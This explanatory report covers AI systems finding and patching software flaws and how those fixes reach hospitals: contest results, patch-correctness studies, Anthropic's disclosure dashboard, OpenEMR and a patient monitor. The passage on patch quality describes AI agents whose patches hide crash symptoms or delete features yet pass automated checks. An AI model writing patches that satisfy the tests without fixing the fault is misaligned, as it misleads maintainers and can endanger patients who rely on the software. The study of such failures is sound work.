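The contest could not fully measure whether a patch was correct, because a patch can pass its tests and still break something the tests don't cover. To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding tool) and MultiRetrieval (a basic patching agent). Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received an input that made the program crash for each flaw.

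Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, and MultiRetrieval did so for 57. The checks confirmed that the program compiled, the crash was gone and the project's tests still passed. Two people then reviewed the patches independently and rejected Claude Code's work on 20 of the 53 flaws (37.7%) and MultiRetrieval's on 26 of the 57 (45.6%). Each agent had three attempts at each flaw and needed only one good patch, so the share of bad patches among all the patches they wrote may have been higher.

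The AI models cost about $340 for the whole experiment, and the human review took two person-weeks. When a patch costs a few dollars to write, checking it is the larger expense.

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of rounds, without fixing what kept the loop going. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. Still others fixed the crash but changed what the program did.

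One of these was in libavif, a library that reads and writes AVIF image files. The patch stopped the crash and passed the tests, but the colours at the edges of the picture came out wrong because the patch mishandled the neighbouring pixels that the program uses to convert colours.

This patch did no harm because the flaw was in a test copy, but the same mistake in a clinical device could be worse than the crash. When a program for viewing scans crashes, staff can see that it has failed and use something else. If it shows a slightly wrong image, they may keep relying on it. A pump that miscalculates a dose after an update is more dangerous still, because it will seem to be working normally. Hospitals and device makers therefore have good reason to test patches slowly, even when AI can write them in 45 minutes.

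The figures for Claude Code and MultiRetrieval do not apply directly to the 43 flaws the teams patched. The contest's tests were stricter because they used crash inputs from every team, and Zhang and colleagues found that most of the teams' systems made such mistakes less often. But they concluded that incorrect patches were still common. Some of the patches for the 43 flaws may be wrong in ways the tests missed.

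### Whether newer models write better patches

Models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best current evidence on whether their patches are correct comes from a September 2026 study in which Shen and colleagues tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the code around them so that a model could not copy a fix it had seen in training. This precaution was needed because, on an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own.

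They also checked the patches more thoroughly than the contest had. A patch had to stop the original crash and a set of related ones, pass the project's tests, and produce the same output as a correct, hand-checked patch on harmless inputs.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped related crashes too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
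| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) with newer models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) with GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

The best agent stopped the crash almost every time, but only 59.2% of its attempts passed every check. Shen and colleagues chose difficult flaws, whose correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so that figure probably understates how well the agent would do on everyday flaws. They also cite a March 2026 study by Team Atlanta, which found that general coding agents with the best models now patch the contest's own flaws well.

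Better models clearly help. OpenHands, a general coding agent, scored 42.3% with GPT-5 and 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have come out since. Spending more on the same model helped very little, with the best agent rising only from 59.2% to 61.5% when the limit went from $5 to $25 per flaw. The contest systems did worse than general agents using the same model, partly because their designers had built in fixed steps to guide weaker models, and those steps now hinder stronger ones.

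The project's own tests miss some bad patches. Among the best agent's patches that passed every other check, about one in eight failed the comparison of outputs. Shen and colleagues read all 18 of these and found that none had properly fixed the flaw. Buttercup removed one crash by deleting an entire feature. A manual review of patches that passed every check found that about 7% from Codex and from Atlantis left the underlying cause partly in place.

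Human developers also make these mistakes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which even developers who knew the code well often fixed the symptom and missed the cause. A fair standard for an AI-written patch is therefore the patch the maker's own staff would have written, which may also be flawed.

Wang and colleagues also show why human review is hard to replace. They compared their new patching agent with Codex on 178 flaws, and automatic checks showed no meaningful difference. Experts judged the patches without knowing which agent had written them. On the 144 flaws that both agents had apparently fixed, the experts preferred the new agent's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and rated the rest equal.

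Some of that review can be automated. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) runs the old and patched versions of a program on the same harmless inputs and looks for differences. One patch in the study stopped a crash by rejecting every valid file name, so the program could no longer create the files it was supposed to, but it still passed all the existing tests. Comparing the two versions reveals the problem immediately. Of the study's patches that changed the program's behaviour, this comparison caught 64%, while the usual tests caught 6%.

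The method is promising for medical devices because the maker always has the old version to compare with. But developers sometimes change a program's behaviour on purpose when they fix a flaw, and the check flags those patches too, so someone has to look at each difference and decide whether it is a mistake. The method also misses about a third of the bad patches, which is too many to rely on it alone for a device that keeps a patient alive.

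### What transfers to a hospital

ARPA-H presented the contest as progress towards safer hospitals, which was partly right because the contest projects included shared libraries that companies build into their own products. The systems found three real flaws in curl alone. An upstream patch for such a library can eventually reach a records system or a bedside monitor, once the product's maker passes it on.

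The contest's conditions were also much more favourable than a hospital's. The systems had the source code, instructions for building each program, and harnesses that let a fuzzer test it straight away. The organisers did not score five tasks that came without harnesses. A hospital rarely has the source code of the products it buys, and a device maker that does have it may have no harness for software that runs only on its own hardware. (Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for its later work on device firmware.)

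Jennifer Roberts, who runs the ARPA-H office that works on this problem, said in DARPA's podcast that the variety of devices in a hospital, all of which have to work around the clock, makes it much harder. In the contest, a system could crash a program thousands of times and restart it. Nobody can do that to a ventilator in use, so the manufacturer needs spare devices or a realistic simulation to test a patch.

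Three of the projects came from healthcare. Two, dcm4che and Dicoogle, store and handle medical images, and the third, healthcare-data-harmonization, converts patient data from one format to another. The organisers planted no flaws in these projects and used them only to see whether the systems would find real ones. The systems found one, a stack overflow in healthcare-data-harmonization. In a Java program like this one, a stack overflow normally crashes the program rather than letting an attacker take control.

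This is weak evidence about health software. Each project had only one harness, which may have reached only a small part of the code, so finding nothing in dcm4che and Dicoogle does not mean they are safe. Because these projects had no planted flaws, nobody knows what share of their flaws the systems could have found. The 86% and 68% come entirely from other kinds of software.

The contest tested the first three of the six steps from a flaw to a protected machine, and part of the fourth. A system like Atlantis might save a maker much of its time, but as in the earlier example, that shortens a hospital's exposure window only if attackers are already using the flaw and the patch is correct.

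### After the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H wanted the teams to use their systems on real software, so they added $1.4 million in prizes for flaws found and fixed in important projects. Each finalist could win up to $200,000. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the widely used database SQLite. They had earned $830,000, or about 59% of the prize money.

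This is stronger evidence of practical value than the contest itself, because the flaws were real and DARPA tracked how the teams worked with the maintainers. Linux and SQLite are also in many products, including medical ones. But 83 is the number of flaws found, and it does not show how many fixes have reached machines in use.

All seven finalists have published their systems for anyone to use. Kathleen Fisher, one of DARPA's office directors, said in the agency's podcast that people could download them and start patching that day. But in March 2026, Chin and colleagues found that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", because the teams had designed them for the contest's cloud service, which no longer existed. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Exceptions included a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

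Chin and colleagues built a common platform that lets such systems run without the contest's cloud, and moved Atlantis onto it. Atlantis then found ten new flaws, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. Running such a system still requires source code and people who can judge the results. A small hospital has neither for most of its equipment, so the likely users are software makers.

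Those makers have been slow to take it up, and so have the operators of hospitals, power grids and other essential services. DARPA has introduced them to the teams, and Carney has spoken at a meeting of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on security. But Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organisations.

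Nighswander said some organisations don't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others think their own security staff are enough. Some are interested but can't get permission, which he described as the biggest limitation so far. A hospital would often need permission from its vendor as well as from its own managers.

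## Anthropic's disclosure record: thousands of flaws reported, hundreds patched

In the follow-up to DARPA's contest, the teams found 83 flaws in real software. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. It also publishes a count for each stage between report and patch. This is the largest public record of flaws found by AI, and it shows fairly clearly where the backlogs are.

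### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, only about 50 organisations got access, and they used it to search their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it restricted access because no AI developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

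Anthropic tested the model on 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. It produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two. Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's defences for the test, so a real attack would have been harder.

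In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists healthcare among the industries that the first group had barely covered, but it does not name the healthcare members. They are probably large suppliers rather than individual hospitals. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations rely on, and Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Suppliers would also be more useful members than hospitals, since they can fix a product for every customer at once.

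*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reported that by October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three levels of access.

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but most of that work is private. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot count the flaws that companies like Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. Outsiders can only follow a separate effort, in which Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports the results.

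### What the counts mean

The table compares the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2 with the counts for May 22.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
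| – after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| – directly, without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The table's 5,087 reports to maintainers include some findings that are not among the 6,009 confirmed flaws, because reports take two routes. Some go through a security firm, which reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they have asked for everything it has. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these direct reports, and some are false alarms.

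Only 1,862 reports came through the reviewed route, which is 31% of the confirmed flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows of many real flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. But the backlog is smaller than the 4,147 confirmed flaws that remain after subtracting those reports, because the firms also count a flaw as confirmed if someone has already reported it or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

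The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. Echo, a software security company, warned that the reviewed findings behind a similar figure in May were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security. If Anthropic sent the most promising findings first, the rest will contain more false alarms.

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled between May and November, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. On an average day, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidate flaws, maintainers received 21 reports, and 3 more flaws got a patch.

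Even the doubling partly reflects a change in how Anthropic counts findings. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made, so it stopped counting the duplicates in November. If it had kept them in the total, the patched share could have been as low as 9%. Because of the duplicates, some maintainers had presumably received reports of the same flaw more than once.

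Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May but 71% in November. Some of the newer reports were days old, and others may have gone to maintainers who had stopped keeping up.

### Why most of the reported flaws have no patch

A flaw can be unpatched even if nobody has been slow to fix it. Under the policy that applied in 2026, maintainers normally had 90 days before Anthropic published the details, so flaws reported after August 4 were still within that period on November 2. These probably make up a large part of the unpatched list, because the number of reported flaws in Anthropic's ledger rose from about 2,300 in early September to about 5,080 in November. The ledger has one entry for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic updates it in batches, so some flaws may have been reported earlier than their addition to the ledger suggests.

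However, not all of the unpatched flaws were reported recently. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, and the 90 days had run out for all of them by late August. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, which is very unlikely, more than 900 would still have had no known patch in November. Some of those were duplicates or false alarms and needed none, but Anthropic confirmed on November 16 that serious flaws were overdue. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave the maintainers responsible for those flaws another 30 days.

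The patch count may also be too low. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning the code.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports when Glasswing began. By May, some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had been patched by then. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but an average of those 75 leaves out the flaws that take longer to patch.

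Organisations that fix their own code move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because these companies can change their own code straight away, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who first has to receive and check a report from a stranger. A device maker has the same advantage when the flaw is in code it wrote itself, at least until it has to test and release the fix.

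### The shortage of people to check the findings

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a fast track for teams that can already keep up with serious, verified reports. Maintainers learn about flaws sooner, but they also have to do the checking that Anthropic could not do fast enough.

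The amount of extra work this creates depends on the quality of the reports, and the evidence on their quality conflicts. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. They accepted 85, judged another 11 real but already known or duplicated, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

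The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, had a worse experience. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the project had published by early November, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, and nine were still pending. An earlier batch of five "confirmed" findings had yielded only one minor flaw after hours of work.

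Both accounts can be accurate. Many researchers have already combed through curl, so the easy flaws are gone and a larger share of new findings will be false alarms. In addition, testers check whether the program really misbehaves, while maintainers also consider whether an attacker could get into a position to exploit it.

The same difference affects severity ratings, which maintainers use to decide what to fix first. The outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 88% of the findings they both assessed, but maintainers often gave lower ratings. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). For example, Claude rated a flaw in Temporal, a tool for running business processes, as critical. Temporal's maintainers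 rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password.

Curl now requires people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly because of the number of reports it receives from all sources, Cornelißen writes. This saves its maintainers time, but anyone can read about such a flaw before a fix exists.

A smaller project suggests that maintainers fix a larger share of flaws when each finding is checked before it is reported. KIberblick, the German site that published Cornelißen's article, runs its own AI search for flaws and checks every finding first. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Although these are the company's own figures, and 120 careful reports are much easier to produce than 5,000, that rate is still far above Anthropic's 12%.

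Money could help with the checking and the patching. In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security that will pay for patching, among other things (TNW, 2026).

### The critics

Security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. His complaint about patches came only two months after the launch, when most maintainers still had time left. His complaint about the details has held up better. Anthropic has a good reason to hide unpatched flaws, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking most of its counts.

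The ledger is a partial remedy because it lets readers check that Anthropic has not changed the details of a finding, but not that the flaw is real. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the original.

Schneier also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting access to Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic intended, because attackers could have used other models.

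In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 217 fixed flaws, only 15 of them new since September. He called the numbers "damning" compared with nearly 12,000 new candidates.

The 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen compared the two and concluded that the 217 are part of the 629. The other 412 have a patch according to the dashboard but no "fixed" status in the ledger.

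A delay in publication may explain some of that gap, since Anthropic normally waited 45 days after a patch before releasing full technical details. But it cannot easily explain all of it, because the dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in early September, and most of those should have been ready to publish 45 days later. Whatever the cause, the ledger is a poor guide to the pace of patching, as its "fixed" entries rose by only 15 while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208.

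VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of the company's own findings. Garrity found better evidence for his worry in September, when he identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

His most interesting figure concerns attacks. VulnCheck has linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that the programme is working, since private reports are supposed to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. Many of the flaws are also only a few months old. (VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Anthropic has in the opposite one.)

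### Google and OpenAI

Other AI companies have similar programmes. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its patching agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, but a patched share like Anthropic's can't be calculated from that figure because it doesn't include the number of flaws reported. OpenAI's Project Daybreak followed in June 2026, with partners who aim to "Patch the Planet", according to *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. In the paper's own tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to patch six difficult flaws, and few of the patches were complete.

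### From an upstream patch to a hospital

Anthropic warns that "patched upstream" does not guarantee that the patch has been widely installed. Hospitals can wait a long time for a fix to reach their devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a trusted website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, so the dashboard can count it as patched even if the maker of a bedside monitor that contains wolfSSL has not yet passed the fix on.

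Anthropic will soon give makers and hospitals less time to respond to the flaws it reports. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, it will publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and after 45 days otherwise, even if no patch exists. Once there is a patch, it will wait 30 days before releasing full technical details, down from 45. Anthropic argues that the old limits were based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, and that different AI models increasingly find the same flaws.

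That is a reasonable argument for software that updates itself, but it is weaker for a hospital that needs 90 days to install a patch. Under the old rule, attackers could have read the full details for the last 45 of those days, and under the new one they can read them for the last 60. Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a longer wait when installing a patch is unusually complicated. Medical devices ought to qualify, but a flaw in a shared library may not, because the library's maintainers can fix it quickly and Anthropic may not know which devices use the library.

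Only one entry in the public list of CVEs clearly involves health software. It is a high-severity flaw that could let someone tamper with database queries in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many countries use to collect and analyse data from clinics. Anthropic may have found more flaws in health software, since it keeps a project's name secret until the disclosure period ends. Hospitals are more likely to meet these flaws in general-purpose software such as Linux, OpenSSL and the PostgreSQL database, which are also on the list.

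## OpenEMR: a health records system scanned and patched with AI

Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November 2026. A smaller effort on OpenEMR, the open-source health records system, got a much higher share of flaws patched. On April 28, 2026, AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, announced that its analyser had found 39 flaws in OpenEMR and that the maintainers had patched all of them. All but one of the flaws received CVE numbers.

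AISLE says more than 100,000 medical providers, with over 200 million patients, use OpenEMR. These figures must be estimates, because anyone can download the software for free and nobody has a full list of the clinics that run it. Many of the clinics are in the United States, but AISLE says OpenEMR also plays a significant role in poorly funded health services elsewhere.

### From the first scan to the last patch

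AISLE gives enough dates in its longer account to work out most of the intervals.

| Date | Event | Time since the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | AISLE's analyser starts on the code | About 4 weeks before |
| Mid-January 2026 | AISLE sends the maintainers its first findings | – |
| February 11 | OpenEMR 8.0.0 comes out with most of the fixes | About 4 weeks |
| March | Three smaller releases bring the rest | About 6 to 11 weeks |
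| Early April | OpenEMR adds the analyser to its code review | About 11 weeks |
| April 28 | AISLE announces the findings | About 15 weeks |

Most of the fixes came out about eight weeks after the scan began and four weeks after the first reports, well within the 90 days that Anthropic was giving maintainers at the time. AISLE reported its findings in batches and does not date the later ones, so some of the March fixes may have been just as quick.

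The conditions were favourable because the maintainers had 39 findings from one company, which proposed a fix for each and stayed to discuss them. AISLE also chose which project to publicise, and a company is likely to pick one that went well. It doesn't say how many of the analyser's findings were false alarms, or how much of the first month its researchers spent ruling them out.

### What the flaws could have exposed

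AISLE's press release calls all 38 catalogued flaws "critical" in its headline. Its own list rates three of them critical.

| Type of flaw | Critical | High | Medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect permission checks | 1 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Database queries, file access and login sessions | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 3 | 15 | 20 | 38 |

In many of the permission flaws, OpenEMR opened whichever record a user requested without checking whether the user was allowed to see it. An attacker would usually have needed some kind of login, but one flaw exposed patients' identities without one. Another, described in AISLE's *CVE-2026-25164*, let any program with a valid access key read or change every patient's documents and insurance data. A third let patient-portal users forge a clinician's signature.

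Cross-site scripting means planting code in a web page so that it runs in someone else's browser. In several of these cases, a patient could have planted code that ran when a doctor or administrator opened the page. The two critical database flaws were the most dangerous. AISLE says they could have let an attacker copy the whole database and, with certain database settings, take over the server.

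Most of the OpenEMR flaws would have let an attacker read or change records, but not shut the system down as ransomware does. A changed record could still hurt a patient if a doctor relied on it. An attacker who controls the server can also shut it down.

Most of these flaws, like the logic error behind the criminals' zero-day in May, don't crash the program, so an AI model that reads code is more likely than a fuzzer to find them. Whether the analyser did better than people would have is less clear. AISLE compares its 38 flaws with the 23 that a human team found in a 2018 audit, but the two searches covered versions of the software eight years apart. Other researchers were also finding flaws in OpenEMR at the time. AISLE says its findings made up more than half of the security advisories the project published that quarter, so up to 38 could have come from elsewhere. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-25127*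 (2026) records a permission flaw from the same weeks that is not on AISLE's list.

### What the AI did and what the maintainers did

The analyser proposed a fix for each of the 38 flaws, using the methods OpenEMR's developers already used to check permissions and clean up user input. AISLE says it produced the patch for one of the critical database flaws itself. In "other cases" the maintainers adapted its proposal, but AISLE doesn't say how many cases there were or how much the maintainers changed. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, wrote that the maintainers "adopted" the proposals for the other critical flaws, which makes the AI's share of the work sound larger than AISLE claimed.

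Missing permission checks are probably among the easier flaws for AI to fix. For the documents and insurance data, other parts of the same file already made the right check, so there was a correct example to follow. The main risk is that a new check is too strict and locks a nurse out of a chart she needs. The maintainers know how clinics use the software, so they are more likely than an automatic test to catch this. AISLE does not report whether any of the fixes caused trouble after release.

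Since April, OpenEMR has also used the analyser on new code. When a developer proposes a change, the analyser checks it for flaws and posts suggested fixes as comments, which the maintainers can accept or ignore. Brady Miller, the doctor who runs the OpenEMR Foundation, said this was "catching and fixing vulnerabilities before they ever reach production", though neither he nor AISLE said how many.

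This may help clinics more than the original scan did, because a flaw that never reaches a release needs no patch. But it doesn't fix the versions that clinics already run. In November, seven months after the change, VulnCheck saw attackers use five newly published OpenEMR flaws against its decoy servers. Some or all of these flaws may have been in older code.

### How well AISLE's account holds up

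Public records support AISLE's account of the individual flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-32122* (2026) describes a flaw that let staff without billing permission see billing data. It rates the flaw medium, as AISLE does, and lists the first March release as the fix. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25927* (2026) cites OpenEMR's advisory for another flaw on AISLE's list, in the medical image viewer.

Such records can confirm that a flaw existed, but they don't show whether AI found it. The GCVE entry lists the method of discovery as "unknown". The best evidence that AI found the flaws is Miller's statement that the analyser "uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities in our codebase". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but AISLE published the statement in its own press release, and his project now uses the company's tools.

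### How many clinics installed the update

AISLE writes of fixes "landing in production within weeks", but the dates it gives are release dates. It doesn't report how many clinics installed the fixes, and there seems to be no public count of outdated OpenEMR installations. The maintainers would struggle to produce one because clinics can run the software on their own servers without telling anyone.

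Old versions of OpenEMR have been a problem before. In January 2023 the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, issued an alert, *Multiple Vulnerabilities in OpenEMR Electronic Health Records System* (2023), about three flaws that newer versions had already fixed. HC3 told users to upgrade, which suggests that some were still running older versions.

BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which many hospitals use, offers a rough comparison. In July 2026 the company fixed serious flaws in it and updated its cloud customers automatically. H-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026) reports that this left nearly 2,000 copies on customers' own servers still reachable from the internet, but not how many of those customers had installed the patch themselves. Someone could survey OpenEMR the same way, though the survey would miss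 clinics that keep their records system off the internet.

An OpenEMR clinic that takes 90 days to install a new version, like the hospital in the earlier example, would have finished installing 8.0.0 on May 12. By then the GCVE record of the image-viewer flaw had been public for nearly 11 weeks and AISLE's full list for two weeks. The clinic would still lack the March fixes, including one for a high-severity flaw that wasn't fixed until version 8.0.0.3, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-34053*.

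Attackers can also learn about OpenEMR's flaws without waiting for a company to publish a list, because the code is public. In NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the record of one flaw that AISLE found links to the lines the maintainers changed to fix it. As far as anyone knows, AISLE found these flaws before attackers did, so a clinic's exposure depended mostly on how soon it updated.

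### The hospital software that Google did not name

Much less is known about a flaw that Google mentioned in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its September 30 announcement of a new AI model. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier leading models had missed it. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, notes that Google did not name the software or say whether it had a patch, and Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, also reports that Google did not name the vendor. There is no public sign that a fix has shipped.

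Google also says Argon can patch flaws without human help. It scored 68% on a test of fixing security flaws, tying for first place. For a closed product, though, the vendor still has to release the patch.

Argon found the flaw while working for Scan for Good, a programme run by Google's subsidiary Wiz. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals and other critical* (Geller, 2026) reports that the service is free and open to any operator of critical infrastructure. According to *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026), AI looks for weaknesses in websites and applications that anyone can reach from the internet. Wiz's researchers confirm each finding and tell the affected organisation privately.

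Two of their examples come from unnamed hospitals. At a public hospital, missing access controls let anyone online take over the channel that sent alerts to staff phones across the hospital. At a private one, a flaw in the appointment-booking site made it possible to take control of a server and exposed patients' clinical information. Wiz helped both hospitals make repairs and says the programme has led to fixes for hundreds of exposures.

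Those repairs are closer to what hospitals need than AISLE's release dates, because Wiz examined systems in use and worked on them with the people who ran them. The flaw that Argon found is harder to deal with because many hospitals use the affected product, and repairing it at one hospital would not protect the rest.

Google is trying to give defenders a head start with these models. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that, at launch, only Google's own teams and members of its Fairwind Program could use Argon. More than 650 organisations had joined the programme. Pogorelec (2026) describes similar targeted access for the next model in October in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*. A hospital vendor outside the programme has to rely on someone else to find and report its flaws.

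### Open and closed records systems

Google had a good reason not to name the product if no fix existed. Naming it would have shown attackers where to look, and most hospitals could have done little except restrict access to the software. Once there is a fix, hospitals that run their own copies need to know about it. American hospitals could search for a flaw in Java, for example, because a federal warning had made them aware of it. In November 2026, they checked their networks and medical devices for the flaw and installed Oracle's fixes, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026).

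Open code helps defenders because anyone can scan it, propose a fix and later check what the maintainers changed. Attackers can scan it too. Closed code makes scanning harder, but Wiz's results suggest that AI can find serious flaws from outside, through the parts of a system that face the internet.

A commercial vendor can give hospitals the information they need without publishing its code. After researchers found two flaws in a hospital management system from Vertikal Systems, the public warning identified the product and the affected versions, which were those from before September 19, 2025. The vendor issued fixes and told customers to update, according to Paubox's *Critical flaws found in Vertikal hospital software now patched*.

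Who installs the updates may matter more to a clinic than whether the code is open. BeyondTrust's cloud customers got their fixes without doing anything. A small practice with its own OpenEMR server has to notice the release, back up its records and find a time to install it, perhaps with no IT staff. If a hosting company does that work, the practice can have open code and quick updates, but it depends on the host to install them promptly.

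Many closed products also contain open code. CISA has warned that a flaw in Grassroots DICOM, an open-source library found in many medical imaging products, could let an attacker crash them. Paubox's *CISA warns flaw could crash medical imaging systems* gives the affected version of the library, but a hospital may not know which of its products contain that version and would have to ask each vendor.

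## The Contec CMS8000 patient monitor: automated analysis of a device already at the bedside

Outsiders can read OpenEMR's source code, but for a bedside device they usually have only the compiled firmware. ARPA-H funded a project to find and fix flaws in such firmware. Its best-known result concerns the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor made in China. On January 30, 2025, CISA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned hospitals about the monitor, and a fix took another five months to reach them.

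### The monitor and its flaws

The CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that shows a patient's heart rhythm, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. It can send these readings over a network to a central screen, where a nurse can watch several patients at once. The monitor came on the market around 2005, according to Englert in the trade magazine TechNation. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* from 2022 covers an earlier set of flaws in the monitor, including passwords written into the software.

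The table lists the newer flaws, with severity scores from CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*.

| Flaw | What it allowed | Severity (out of 10) | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
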